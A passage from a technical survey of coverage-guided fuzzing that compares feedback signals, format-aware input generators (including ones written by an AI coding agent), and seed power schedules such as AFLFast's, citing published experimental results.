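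*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) reports that extra feedback improved results on some targets but not on others. cuFuzz tests programs that run partly on Nvidia graphics processors, and its feedback includes a record of the code that runs on the graphics chip. On programs with available source code, it needed fewer runs than AFL++ to reach the same coverage. But each run took longer, and AFL++ either reached the same coverage sooner or ended with more. On closed-source libraries, where AFL++ had no instrumentation inside the code to guide it, the record from the graphics chip led to substantially higher coverage.

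Whether feedback is worth using also depends on how much time is available for testing. *WuppieFuzz* (2025), on a fuzzer for web services, notes that instrumentation takes work to set up and suggests black-box fuzzing when there is only time for a quick test.

### When random testing beats a smarter method

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how slow a smarter method can become before random testing overtakes it. They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups. Within a group, either every input triggers the same error or none does. The tester doesn't know in advance which groups trigger errors.

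Random testing picks every input with equal probability and takes one unit of time per test. It may test some groups many times and miss others. The smarter method, which is idealised, tests each group exactly once, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. Confidence, written x, is the share of all inputs that belong to groups already tested. If that share is 90% and no error has appeared, the program works correctly for at least 90% of inputs.

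The idealised method covers groups at a steady rate, so on average it reaches confidence x after ckx units of time. For random testing, consider a group that contains a share p of all inputs. The chance of missing it in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the untested share. This contribution can't exceed 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, whatever the size of the group. The k groups together therefore leave at most k/(en) untested, and random testing reaches confidence x after at most k/(e(1 − x)) units. Setting the two times equal gives the largest cost at which the smarter method could still keep up:

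c = 1 / (ex(1 − x))

For 90% confidence, c is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the smarter method has to take less than 41 milliseconds per test, even though it never tests the same group twice. In simulations, Böhme and Paul found that it often had to be much faster than this, because the formula assumes the group sizes that are worst for random testing. With many groups of equal size, the limit at 90% confidence is only about 2.6.

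The limit does not depend on the size of the program. But many forms of analysis take longer on larger programs, so their time per test eventually exceeds the limit. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, the 2014 version of the work, Böhme and Paul conclude that random testing is more efficient than such methods above some program size.

The comparison changes when the aim is to find errors. Confidence counts inputs, so an error that only one input in four billion triggers hardly affects it. For a fixed time budget of n units, Böhme and Paul derive a second limit:

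c = (n/k) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

Here q is the share of inputs in the smallest group that triggers an error. With 1,000 groups and a budget of 10,000 units, if q is one in a thousand, random testing will almost certainly find the error, and the smarter method is worth using only if it is at most 10 times slower. If q is one in a million, random testing has only about a 1% chance of finding the error, and the limit rises to about 1,000 times, so a much slower method can be worth using when errors are rare.

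A grey-box fuzzer differs from both of these methods. It tests the same group many times, and it can't jump straight to a tiny group as the idealised method does. Its instrumentation also takes much less computing time than the kind of program analysis Böhme and Paul had in mind, so Böhme and Paul's limits do not predict when AFL will beat a blind fuzzer.

They also suggest combining the two approaches. Random testing finds new groups quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while the systematic method finds them at a steady pace. Their hybrid starts with random tests and switches to the systematic method when that is expected to find more new groups per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the more efficient of the two methods, or better.

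## When inputs are built with knowledge of their format

In Zalewski's tests, coverage feedback helped most when the target rejected nearly every input. A generator avoids this problem by writing files that follow the format's rules. For the picture parser, it would write P and X, pick a row length from 0 to 255 and add that many pixels. Of the 256 possible lengths, 191 overrun the 64-place store, so the generator would probably expose the bug within two files, without any signal from inside the parser. A grey-box fuzzer that starts from "hello" needs a few thousand runs to find it.

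But a generator also contains its author's assumptions. If the author believed that no row could be longer than 64 pixels, the generator would never produce a file that triggers the bug.

Some generators encode so much about their inputs that their developers left out feedback. *Fuzzing with Agents?*, by Vasudev Vikram and Rohan Padhye, gives two examples. Csmith generates C programs for testing compilers and avoids every operation whose result the language leaves undefined. SQLancer generates database queries that fit the tables they refer to. Such tools take a lot of work to build, and each suits only one kind of target. If knowledge of the format could always replace feedback, testers would need the coverage signal only when they lacked that knowledge.

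### Mutating a generator's choices

A fuzzer can also combine knowledge of the format with coverage feedback. AFL's usual mutations would ruin many of a generator's files, since changing one byte of an XML document often breaks a tag. *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (2018) describes mutating the generator's choices instead. Zest replaces the generator's source of random numbers with a string of bytes, and the generator reads the next byte or bytes whenever it needs a random number. The same string always produces the same input, so a coverage-guided fuzzer can treat the string like any other seed.

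Suppose an XML generator reads one byte for an element's name (0 for a, 1 for b, 2 for c) and another for its number of child elements, then builds each child the same way.

| Bytes | Resulting document |
|---|---|
| 0 2 1 0 2 0 | a, containing b and c |
| 0 1 1 0 2 0 | a, containing only b |
| 0 2 1 1 2 0 | a, containing b, which contains c; the bytes run out before a's second element |

Changing the second byte removes an element, and the document stays well formed. The last row changes only the fourth byte, but this moves c inside b and leaves the string too short. Zest has rules for strings that are too short or too long. Vikram and Padhye point out that a change to an early choice can still restructure the whole input. This is a weakness because coverage guidance relies on small steps from a promising seed.

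*FormatFuzzer* (Dutra, Gopinath and Zeller, 2021) applies the idea to binary files such as images and videos. It turns a written description of a format into a generator that works out lengths and checksums itself. It also produces a parser that takes an existing file and recovers a byte string from which the generator would produce that file. For most fields, the generator breaks the description's rules about once in 128 choices, so that it also produces some files the description doesn't allow.

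### More valid files, but less coverage

Dutra and colleagues ran the generator with and without coverage feedback on programs for ten formats and compared it with AFL++ mutating ordinary files. Each run lasted 8 hours, or 24 hours for the video formats MP4 and AVI. The table shows the average share of the program's lines that each method reached over ten runs.

| Format | Generator alone | Generator with feedback | AFL++ without the generator |
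|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 22.7% | 25.7% | 20.7% |
| JPG | 24.2% | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| GIF | 68.7% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| MIDI | 12.3% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| MP4 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| ZIP | 33.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| PCAP | 11.5% | 21.1% | 24.0% |
| AVI | 5.8% | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| WAV | 21.7% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| BMP | 27.8% | 27.9% | 30.7% |

Feedback raised the generator's coverage on every format except MIDI, although the gains on WAV and BMP were tiny. AFL++ reached more lines than the unguided generator on eight of the ten formats, even though the generator produced about five times as many valid files on average. This is partly because AFL++'s invalid files run error-handling code that the generator's files mostly miss. AFL++ also started from about 11 sample files per format, some with features that the format descriptions lacked. The guided generator probably started from the same samples,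 so feedback may not account for its whole gain.

Dutra and colleagues also added format-aware mutations to AFL++'s usual ones. This combination reached significantly more lines of code than AFL++ alone on four formats, and significantly fewer on none. Both setups used coverage feedback, so the gain came from knowledge of the format.

### Generators written by people and by an AI agent

The FormatFuzzer descriptions were incomplete, and feedback might help less with a better generator. To test this, Vikram and Padhye gave the source code of seven Java targets to an AI coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, which had up to an hour per target to write and refine a generator. They compared these generators with ones that people had written for earlier studies. Each generator ran for three hours with Zest's coverage guidance and for three hours with purely random choices, with five repeats.

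Guidance significantly increased branch coverage on all seven targets when humans wrote the generators, by 40% on average, but made no significant difference on any of them when an agent did. The agent worked in three configurations, which gave it different amounts of help in finding the conditions that blocked unexplored code. Guidance changed coverage in these configurations by −0.1%, +0.8% and +2.0% on average.

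Much of the 40% average gain comes from one target, a library that unpacks BZip2 files, where the gain was 229%. The smallest gain was 3%, on a compiler for ChocoPy, a small typed version of Python. Without BZip2, the average gain is 8% or 9%.

The human-written BZip2 generator produced random bytes and didn't use any knowledge of the format. A BZip2 file has to begin with the letters BZh, followed by a block marker and the tables needed to decode the data. Coverage guidance let the fuzzer build this structure gradually, much as AFL did with JPEG. The agent's generator wrote the whole structure and produced a valid file every time, which left little for guidance to improve.

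The ChocoPy generator, also written by people, was built with much more knowledge of its target. It kept a list of the classes it had declared and based new classes on them, as the compiler's deeper checks require. Guidance added only 3% to its coverage. How much a generator encodes about its target therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The agent did badly on BCEL, a library for reading and writing compiled Java programs. The human-written generator calls BCEL's own construction functions, and the resulting files pass all three stages of the library's verifier. The agent could see these functions in the source code, but it wrote the files byte by byte, and the library rejected many of them early. The agent's coverage was 54% below the human-written generator's, although it ran more than six times as many inputs per second.

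BCEL also counts against the idea that feedback makes up for missing knowledge. The generator's files fail early, which should leave plenty of room for improvement, yet coverage guidance made no significant difference here either. For BZip2, the explanation that fits is that the generator had left little for guidance to improve, but that can't be true of BCEL.

The comparison could also have missed a small benefit from guidance, because the agent wrote a new generator for each repeat and differences between the generators add noise.

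Vikram and Padhye measured coverage but did not count bugs. The difference matters for one of the agent's ChocoPy generators, which made every method return a constant so that the value would have the right type. This generator can't trigger any compiler bug that appears only when a method returns a longer expression, whichever bytes the fuzzer supplies.

### Counting planted bugs

*Etna* (Keles, Shi et al., 2026) compares test methods by which planted bugs they find. Its platform checks small programs against properties, such as "inserting a key into a valid search tree gives another valid search tree". Here the first tree must be valid. This requirement is called a precondition, and an input that violates it does not test the property. Each task pairs a planted bug with a property that the bug breaks. A method solves the task only if it finds the bug within 60 seconds in all ten trials.

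One of the methods was FuzzChick, a tool for Rocq, a language used for machine-checked proofs. FuzzChick starts from a naive generator, which builds random values of the right type, and adds mutation guided by branch coverage. The mutation didn't help on red-black trees, which are self-balancing search trees. FuzzChick left 25 tasks unsolved, compared with 23 for the naive generator. A hand-written generator that always met the precondition solved every task in under ten seconds.

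FuzzChick did better on a program that is supposed to stop secret data from affecting public results. Testing it requires two input machine states that differ only in their secrets, which the naive generator almost never produces. FuzzChick solved roughly 30 tasks in at least one trial, but fewer than 10 in all ten trials. The hand-written generator was again clearly the best.

As with ParserFuzz, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the coverage signal, because only the guided tool mutates saved inputs. On this program, building an input took four times as long as mutating one, so part of FuzzChick's advantage may come from speed.

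FuzzChick's results also depended on how it used its feedback. Keles and colleagues found a bug in FuzzChick that had been filling its corpus with uninteresting seeds, and the figures above come from the repaired version. In *Programmable Property-Based Testing*, Keles, Frank and colleagues (2026) then used the secrecy program to test 21 ways of storing seeds and dividing effort among them. Only the versions that kept seeds in order of priority found bugs consistently, and 34 of the 65 tasks were not solved by any version.

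Etna also includes tests in OCaml, where a tool called Crowbar can run the same generator with or without AFL's guidance. When a hand-written generator already met the precondition, guidance added overhead for very little gain. This result, measured in bugs found, agrees with the results for agent-written Java generators. However, Etna's programs are small and its time limit is one minute, so guidance might still help in longer tests of larger programs.

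### Feedback for the author of the tests

The agent in the Java study had already used feedback while writing its generators, before they were tested. It ran two-minute fuzzing sessions and looked at the inputs Zest had saved. In one BZip2 run, it corrected the limits on a single field and replaced approximate structures with exact ones, and coverage rose by 88% from one version to the next. The study therefore shows that feedback adds little to the finished generator, but not that the agent could have written the generator equally well without it.

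Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this earlier use of feedback in *FuzzAgent*, a group of AI agents that prepares and runs fuzzing for C and C++ libraries, including writing the harnesses. One agent studies which code the tests have missed and proposes what the next harness should do. Lyu and colleagues switched off only this agent and ran five 24-hour trials on each of 20 libraries. Total coverage fell from 179,619 branches to 146,508, or about 18%. On 18 of the libraries, final coverage was clearly higher with the agent than without it.

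AFL++ did the fuzzing in both arms of the experiment and used its own coverage feedback throughout. The experiment therefore measures how much coverage information helps the system that writes the tests, so it does not contradict the finding that a generator built with knowledge of the input format gains little from guided mutation.

A harness for the compression library zlib shows how the two kinds of feedback differ. The harness called the main compression function but never supplied an optional file header, so the code that handles extra data in the header never ran. AFL++ could not reach this code by mutating the input, because the input did not control whether the harness supplied a header. The coverage report listed the blocked branch and an unused function for setting the header. FuzzAgent then wrote a harness that correctly called this function between setting up the compressor and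 using it.

In the same system, knowledge increased coverage even when feedback was already in use. Compared with starting AFL++ with neither samples nor a dictionary, starting it with sample files that the agents had collected increased coverage by about 20%, and a dictionary of format keywords increased it by about 12%. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the language model, DeepSeek V3.2, with the stronger GLM-5.2, total coverage rose by 18%, with coverage feedback on in both cases.

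Using both feedback and knowledge of the format brings little extra benefit when they get inputs past the same checks. For example, a generator that writes the BZip2 header saves the fuzzer from having to discover it. Combining them helps more when the author's knowledge has gaps. With zlib, FuzzAgent needed the coverage report to find the code that fuzzing had missed and an understanding of the library to reach it.

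## Choosing a more detailed signal

AFL's edges and hit counts are one possible signal. In *State Space Search in Fuzzing*, Herrera (2024) surveyed 79 coverage-guided fuzzers published between 2013 and 2022 and found that most relied entirely on the route a run takes through the code, usually recorded as edges. A more detailed signal can save partial successes that edges miss, but it can also fill the corpus with files that barely differ.

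### Calling context and paths

Blocks are the coarsest signal in common use, followed by edges and then edges with hit counts. None of these shows where a function call came from, although a function can be safe when called from one place and unsafe from another.

Herrera gives the example of a function that fills a 128-byte buffer. Two other functions call it with the correct size, but the main program can also call it directly, with a size taken from the input. Suppose an earlier file reached the function through one of the safe callers. If a later file makes the main program call the function directly, the same code inside the function runs again. An edge-guided fuzzer may therefore discard that file, even if one more change to the size would overflow the buffer.

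A context-sensitive signal combines each edge with the chain of calls that led to it. *Be Sensitive and Collaborative* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a running number. At each call, the instrumentation XORs the position of the next instruction into the number. When the function returns, it XORs in the same position again, which cancels the first XOR. The number therefore depends on which calls are still in progress. One flaw is that the values also cancel out if a function calls itself twice from the same place.

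Tavis Ormandy used calling context to find a buffer overflow in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. The bug had survived for almost ten years in heavily fuzzed code. According to Herrera, it went unnoticed partly because the test coverage figures for the vulnerable area were good.

A signal can also record sequences of edges. Suppose one file runs blocks 1, 3 and 4 of a program, and another runs blocks 2, 3 and 5. A third file that runs blocks 1, 3 and 5 takes no new edge, but it is the first to go from 1 to 3 to 5. A signal that treats two successive edges as one unit would count it as new. Longer sequences capture decisions that lie further apart. *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) cites an example by John Regehr of a bug that tests can miss even if they cover every pair of successive edges.

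In *Towards Path-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, Priamo, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) record the whole path through each function. The compiler attaches numbers to some of the jumps, and the program adds them up as it runs. If a function makes two yes-or-no decisions in a row, the first can add 0 or 2 and the second 0 or 1, so the total identifies one of four paths. The total resets each time a loop repeats, because otherwise the number of paths could be unlimited.

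In their example, a program writes past the end of an array only if it takes a particular early branch, later reaches a particular write, and has an input longer than 50 characters. A short input that meets the first two conditions may cover only edges the fuzzer has already seen. A fuzzer that uses the path signal keeps this input because its path is new, and then only has to make it longer.

### Memory accesses and data flow

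A program can follow the same path for two files and still handle different data. In the picture parser, rows of 60 and 65 pixels give the same hit-count signal, but the parser writes the 65th pixel to an address that no shorter row reaches. Wang and colleagues tested a signal that combines each edge with the addresses the program reads or writes after taking it. With this signal, any row longer than all earlier ones counts as new, so the fuzzer can approach the overrun one pixel at a time. It may also keep 64 harmless pictures that differ only in row length, whereas with hit counts it would keep at most eight of them.

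Data-flow signals record where a program creates data and where it later uses that data. Herrera's fuzzer, DatAFLow, gives each selected variable a random tag when the program creates it, then combines the tag with the place of each use. The tester chooses how much to record about a use. Herrera's example program has a table of three functions and reads it in two places. Recording only that a read happened gives two possible entries, and recording the row as well gives six. DatAFLow can also record the value read, which may produce far more entries when the value depends on the input.

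### Comparisons that succeed only as a whole

Edge-based signals don't help when a program compares several bytes in one step. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* gives the example of a function that tests whether a four-byte number equals one fixed value. The program takes the same edge whether three of the bytes are correct or none are.

One remedy is laf-intel, a set of compiler changes that splits the comparison into four one-byte tests, each of which runs only if the previous one succeeded. Every correct byte then leads to a new edge, as in the "bad!" program. Under the same assumptions, the average number of tries falls from about 4.3 billion to 10,240, with no changes to the fuzzer.

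libFuzzer's value profile leaves the comparison whole but records how many bits differ between the two numbers. Any difference it has not seen before at that comparison counts as new. Suppose 16 of the 32 bits are wrong, and the fuzzer flips one random bit of the number at a time, always continuing from the closest value so far. It then needs about 108 flips on average. In practice it also spends time on other seeds, because this one comparison can add up to 33 files to the corpus, one for each possible number of differing bits.

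Redqueen, another fuzzer, logs both sides of the comparison. If the file contains "hell" at the relevant place, the log shows that the program compared "hell" with the required value. The fuzzer searches the file for "hell", replaces it with the required value and runs the program again. This can solve the test in a few runs. Herrera explains that the method relies on parts of the input appearing directly in the program's memory or registers. Direct replacement fails if the program first converts the bytes into something else, such as a checksum.

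AFL++ includes a version of this method called CmpLog. How much it helps seems to depend on the seeds. Redqueen's developers tested Redqueen on readelf, which displays the contents of Linux executable files, starting from a seed of ordinary text characters. When Herrera repeated the experiment, an older fuzzer without comparison feedback reached less than 1% of readelf's code from that seed, but about 38% from valid input.

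Herrera saw a similar pattern on the font library FreeType. Starting from an empty file, AFL reached 17% of the code and AFL++ with CmpLog reached 34%. Starting from a reduced collection of sample files, AFL reached 48% and AFL++ reached 44%. The two fuzzers differ in other ways too, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparison feedback, but they fit the idea that it helps most when the tester has no files that already pass the checks.

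Comparison feedback also can't help with a comparison that never runs. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026) describes a seed that contains the text "ello", which a later check requires. An earlier check stops the seed first, so it takes the same path as less useful seeds, and a tool that thins out seeds by coverage discards it as a duplicate.

### Program state and variables marked by a person

Some bugs depend on a combination of values that no single comparison reveals. *Fuzzing in the 2020s* (Fioraldi, 2023) presents InvsCov, a fuzzer that first observes sample runs and infers which values and relationships usually hold in each block. If the sample pictures for the parser have rows of 10 to 40 pixels, InvsCov might infer that the row length never exceeds 40. A file with a row of 50 breaks this rule and counts as new, even though its edges and hit-count ranges are familiar. InvsCov needs no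 information about what a row is or whether the rule matters. It led to the discovery of two vulnerabilities in a library that OSS-Fuzz was testing every day.

Network servers pose a related problem, since a server may run much the same code for a command before and after the user logs in. A fuzzer can pair each edge with the stage of the conversation, taken from the server's reply codes or a variable in its memory, so that a familiar command counts as new when it runs at a new stage. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* widens the signal by recording an operating system and its firmware together, so a request that changes only the firmware's behavior can also become a seed. The fuzzer built on this idea found a previously unknown vulnerability, CVE-2025-40031.

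Where no automatic signal captures the relevant state, a person can mark it. IJON, which Aschermann and colleagues presented in 2020, lets a tester add short annotations to the source code that make the fuzzer treat new values of a variable as new behaviour, or try to maximise a value. In a maze game, for example, every step may run the same code wherever the player stands. If the tester marks the player's coordinates, the fuzzer saves a seed for each new square it reaches and can explore the maze from there. In the picture parser, marking the row length as a value to maximise would guide the fuzzer towards the overrun without making it keep a file for every address.

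This requires the tester to understand which variable matters, but not how to reach the right value. *GraphFuzz* (2025), on programs that compute properties of graphs (networks of points and links), shows that a signal chosen for the task can also take less computation than coverage. Signals designed for each algorithm sped up the discovery of four out of six bugs. A version that used only these signals tested about 40 times as many graphs as one that also recorded code coverage, and performed better. Its corpus was much larger than with coverage alone, but still manageable.

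### What sensitivity means

Wang and colleagues define when one signal is more detailed, or more sensitive, than another. A signal C takes a program P and an input I and produces a record C(P, I). C₁ is more sensitive than C₂ if both of these conditions hold:

- For every program, any two inputs with the same record under C₁ also have the same record under C₂.
- For at least one program, two inputs have the same record under C₂ but different records under C₁.

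By this definition, edges are more sensitive than blocks, and sequences of eight edges are more sensitive than sequences of four. But neither calling context nor memory accesses is more sensitive than the other, because each can reveal differences that the other misses. Even a record of the program's complete path is not more sensitive than memory accesses, since the program can follow the same path on two files but access different addresses.

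A fuzzer usually reaches a crash through a chain of mutated files. If one of these files produces no new signal, the fuzzer discards it and the chain breaks. A more sensitive signal keeps more chains intact, but the fuzzer then has to divide its time among more seeds.

### A comparison of seven signals

Wang and colleagues built six alternatives to AFL's edge signal: calling context, sequences of two, four and eight edges, memory accesses, and memory writes alone. They tested these and the edge signal on 221 programs. Of these, 205 came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and each contained one deliberate vulnerability. The researchers ran two copies of the fuzzer on each of these programs for six hours and repeated the test ten times.

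Fuzzing with edges as the signal crashed about 89 of the 205 programs on average. Calling context and all three sequence lengths did better, while both memory signals did worse. No signal was best on every program. Over the ten rounds, fuzzing with calling context crashed 13 programs that fuzzing with edges did not, but missed six that edges caught.

Wang and colleagues traced the chain of seeds behind each crash to find out whether sensitivity explained these differences. In 9 of the 13 cases where only the fuzzer using calling context found the crash, a fuzzer using the edge signal would have discarded at least one seed in the chain. In the 6 cases where only the edge signal led to the crash, the fuzzer using calling context would have kept every seed. It must have missed those crashes for another reason, such as chance or having too many other seeds to work through.

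Fuzzing with the memory-access signal, the most sensitive one, crashed the fewest programs overall, but it crashed one that fuzzing with the other signals did not. It also found the most bugs, 301 compared with 261 for edges, in a version of the Unix program "who" with many planted errors.

The researchers also ran each signal on 12 ordinary applications for 48 hours, six times. These four programs show how much the corpus could grow:

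| Program | Edges | Calling context | Sequences of eight edges | Memory accesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gif2png | 1,039 seeds, 4 crashes | 2,037 seeds, 4 crashes | 3,840 seeds, 4 crashes | 151,008 seeds, 3 crashes |
| info2cap | 4,966 seeds, 1,446 crashes | 12,555 seeds, 1,063 crashes | 17,104 seeds, 943 crashes | 76,048 seeds, 481 crashes |
| size | 2,117 seeds, no crashes | 4,860 seeds, 1 crash | 10,278 seeds, 1 crash | 111,978 seeds, no crashes |
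| nm | 12,566 seeds, no crashes | 49,307 seeds, 1 crash | 23,322 seeds, 1 crash | 133,460 seeds, no crashes |

Several distinct crashes can come from the same bug, so the large crash counts for info2cap may reflect far fewer bugs. On size and nm, some extra detail led to a crash that edge coverage missed, but the memory signal did not, despite its much larger corpus.

Since the signals had different strengths, Wang and colleagues tried combining them. They ran 14 copies of the fuzzer on each competition program for six hours. When all 14 copies used edges, they crashed 94 programs. When two copies used each of the seven signals, they crashed 109, or 110 if they exchanged seeds across signals. On the other programs, the mixed group always beat the edge-only group when it did not exchange seeds across signals. When it did, its results were inconsistent and sometimes worse than with edges alone,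 perhaps because exchanging seeds takes time.

The combination also matched Driller, which adds white-box analysis to AFL. Driller had crashed 77 of the 131 programs from the competition's qualifying round using 12,640 hours of processor time, and the combination crashed 77 or 78 using 11,004 hours.

### When hit counts and data flow get in the way

Hit counts are a modest refinement of edges, yet even they can produce too many seeds. The comparison of AFL with a copy that lacks hit counts, by Fioraldi and colleagues, gave these results on the scale used in their test of the novelty rule:

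| Test | Edges with hit counts | Edges only |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, 25 programs | 74.36 | 88.09 |
| Coverage, 22 other programs | 99.63 | 97.99 |

The bug result depends on a few programs. Hit counts had the higher median on six programs and plain edges on five, with no difference on the rest. Plain edges scored higher overall because the score reflects the size of each gap. Only two of the six wins for hit counts were statistically significant, compared with four of the five for plain edges. On the Grok image decoder, plain edges found more bugs and reached more code.

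According to the researchers, hit counts create up to eight states for every edge, so AFL keeps nearly identical files and spends its time on them instead of on files close to unexplored code. This wasn't a general effect, since hit counts gave slightly better coverage on the second set of programs. The two tests used different programs and measures, so they don't show that hit counts improve coverage while reducing the number of bugs found.

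Data-flow signals also take longer to record. Herrera found that, on standard benchmark programs, AFL++'s edge instrumentation made a run about 1.2 times as long, while DatAFLow made it 11 to 15 times as long. Herrera then ran both fuzzers on 15 test programs with known bugs, five times for 24 hours each. AFL++ found 60 bugs, and DatAFLow's six versions together found 41. DDFuzz, which adds selected data dependencies to edge coverage, found 44.

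DatAFLow did best, finding 39 bugs, when it recorded only that a use had happened, and worst when it also recorded the values. But tracking data flow also revealed bugs that tracking edges missed. DatAFLow was the only fuzzer to find one bug in the interpreter for the Lua programming language, which no fuzzer had triggered in earlier tests on the same benchmark. The data-flow fuzzers were also faster than AFL++ on 14% of the bugs found, while AFL++ was fastest on 60%.

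### Keeping path signals under control

Path signals can produce even more near-duplicates than hit counts. Priamo and colleagues fuzzed 18 programs for 24 hours and compared the number of seeds under edge and path signals. Switching from edge to path signals barely increased the number for the image tool exiv2, from 2,071 to 2,153, but raised it from 3,538 to 191,297 for infotocap, which converts descriptions of text terminals. At 1,000 runs a second, a fuzzer that divided a day evenly among infotocap's final seeds could give each one about 24,400 runs under edge signals, but only about 450 under path signals.

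The researchers tried two ways of limiting this growth. The first periodically pauses the fuzzer and reduces the corpus to files that still cover every edge seen so far. This gives the remaining seeds more time, though discarded paths can return later. The second builds a corpus with edge-guided fuzzing, then switches to paths. With the best configuration, path-aware fuzzing found 10.1% more bugs overall. The researchers also found 11 previously unknown vulnerabilities, five of which traditional fuzzers had missed.

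Zekun Wang (2025), in *Path Reduction and Coverage Complexity for Fuzzing*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Wang's method shortens every loop to a fixed number of repetitions before comparing paths, so a loop that runs 42 times can count the same as one that runs twice. With this method, recording paths within each function performed about as well as recording edges. Recording the path through the whole program found 23% fewer bugs and 5% fewer edges than recording edges.

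Zekun Wang attributes the difference to the rapid growth in the number of possible paths, which is also why AFL ignores combinations of familiar edges. If a program calls five functions in a row, each with ten possible paths, recording each function separately gives 50 possible entries, but recording the whole path gives 100,000. The best-performing signals in these tests were those whose number of possible entries grew in proportion to program size.

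The two studies used different benchmarks, but their results are compatible. Both recorded paths one function at a time, and Priamo and colleagues got their best results by also controlling which seeds the fuzzer worked on. *FOX* (2024) limits the growth by using its finer signal only at branches with a side that no input has taken, where the extra detail could still lead to new code.

### How a bad choice shows

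When a signal is too detailed for its target, the fuzzer keeps adding seeds to the corpus without reaching new code or finding new faults. On gif2png, the fuzzer kept 145 times as many seeds with the memory-access signal as with the edge signal, and found one fewer crash. The signal's own total can't reveal the problem, because every near-duplicate raises that total. For example, fuzzing with Zekun Wang's path signals found up to 1,020% more paths than fuzzing with the edge signal on a test of the PNG library libpng, but whole-program paths led to fewer bugs across the benchmark.

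Testers can check for this by running an edge-guided copy of the fuzzer for the same length of time and counting the edges reached in both runs. If the detailed signal adds thousands of seeds but reaches no more edges and finds no more faults than the edge-guided copy, the extra seeds are probably near-duplicates. A large corpus alone is not enough reason to reject a signal. On nm, calling context kept nearly four times as many seeds as edge coverage did and found a crash that edge coverage missed.

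## Deciding which inputs get more effort

A fuzzer with thousands of seeds has to select which ones to mutate and how many times. A seed's energy is the number of mutations it receives each time the fuzzer selects it, and a power schedule is the rule that assigns energy to seeds.

In the "bad!" program, always mutating the newest seed cut the average number of tries from 10,240 to 4,096. On a real program, the newest seed is often no better than the rest, so the fuzzer needs another way to recognise promising seeds. Böhme points out that choosing the seed on the least likely path also cuts the total for "bad!" to about 4,000.

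The number of mutations a fuzzer tries in each seed's turn also matters. Böhme and colleagues calculate that a fuzzer that tried 65,536 mutations of each seed in a row would need about 262,000 runs to crash the program. A useful mutation appears after 1,024 tries on average, so most of each turn is wasted.

### AFL's default score

AFL gives each seed a score and scales the seed's number of random mutations accordingly. Fioraldi and colleagues describe the main parts of the score. AFL multiplies it by 0.1 to 3 based on the seed's speed relative to the average, and by 0.25 to 3 based on how many coverage-map cells the seed fills. Newly found seeds get a temporary bonus. The last multiplier rises with depth, the number of generations between the seed and the starting file, because blind fuzzing would have been unlikely to produce a distant descendant. Slides on AFL by Kumar and Chowdhury (2018)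 give the depth multiplier a range of 1 to 5.

In AFL, a seed with multipliers of 2 for speed, 1.5 for coverage and 3 for depth gets nine times the basic number of mutations. AFL can extend a seed's turn if it is producing new seeds, but the seed's next turn starts from about the same number, even if its earlier mutations achieved little. Böhme and colleagues report that AFL often generates 80,000 inputs in one turn, which takes about a minute.

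### Why most inputs follow a few common paths

Böhme and colleagues built AFLFast, a version of AFL with a different schedule. They had first modelled fuzzing as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with chances that depend only on the current state. In their model, each state is a path through the program, which AFLFast identifies by the whole coverage record of a run. The chance of moving from path i to path j, written pᵢⱼ, is the chance that mutating the seed for path i gives an input that takes path j.

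On average, the fuzzer needs 1/pᵢⱼ mutations of that seed to reach path j. In the "bad!" program, the word "bill" passes only the first check. A mutation turns it into a word beginning with "ba" once in 1,024 tries. About three quarters of the mutations leave it on the same path, and nearly all the others replace the b, so the word fails the first check.

Most programs that read files have a similar imbalance, because a mutation is much more likely to break a file than to repair one. Böhme and colleagues illustrate this by suggesting that 90% of the mutations of a valid image might take the path that rejects invalid files, compared with 99.999% of the mutations of an invalid one. Most of the fuzzer's inputs therefore soon take that path, whichever seed it starts from. When they ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, 30% of the paths it found had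 received a single input each, while 10% had each received between 1,000 and 100,000.

A schedule that ignores this adds to the imbalance. In one worked example, the fuzzer starts from the seed "ball" and has to reach "bad!", the input that triggers the crash. It gives each seed 512 mutations per turn and finds the crash after 11 turns, or 5,632 inputs. Only two of those turns go to the seed that begins with "bad", and 2,560 of the inputs don't begin with "b".

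### AFLFast's schedule

AFLFast sets a seed's energy with this formula:

energy = min(α × 2ˢ / (β × f), M)

Here α is AFL's own score for the seed, β is a constant greater than 1 that keeps early turns short, and s is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed. f is the number of inputs so far that took the seed's path, including those the fuzzer discarded. M is an upper limit, about 160,000 in AFL.

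Suppose α/β is 1,000 for two seeds, which AFL would treat alike, and the fuzzer has chosen each four times, so 2ˢ is 16. One seed lies on the path that rejects invalid files, which 50,000 inputs have taken. Its energy is 16,000/50,000, or 0.32, less than one mutation. The other lies on a path that 20 inputs have taken, so its energy is 800. If 25 inputs have taken that path by the seed's next turn, 2ˢ is 32 and the seed's energy rises to 1,280.

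The fuzzer doubles the number of mutations each time it picks a seed because pᵢⱼ is unknown, so it can't calculate how many the seed needs. On "bad!", turns of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 add up to 1,023 mutations, almost exactly the average needed to find the next character. A variant of the schedule skips any seed whose path has received more inputs than the average path. With this rule, the fuzzer skips the old seeds as soon as a new one appears, and the total comes to about 4,096 mutations even though the fuzzer isn't given the best seed in advance.

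AFLFast also changes the order of the queue. It first picks the seeds it has chosen least often and, among those, the ones that exercise the rarest paths.

### What AFLFast gained

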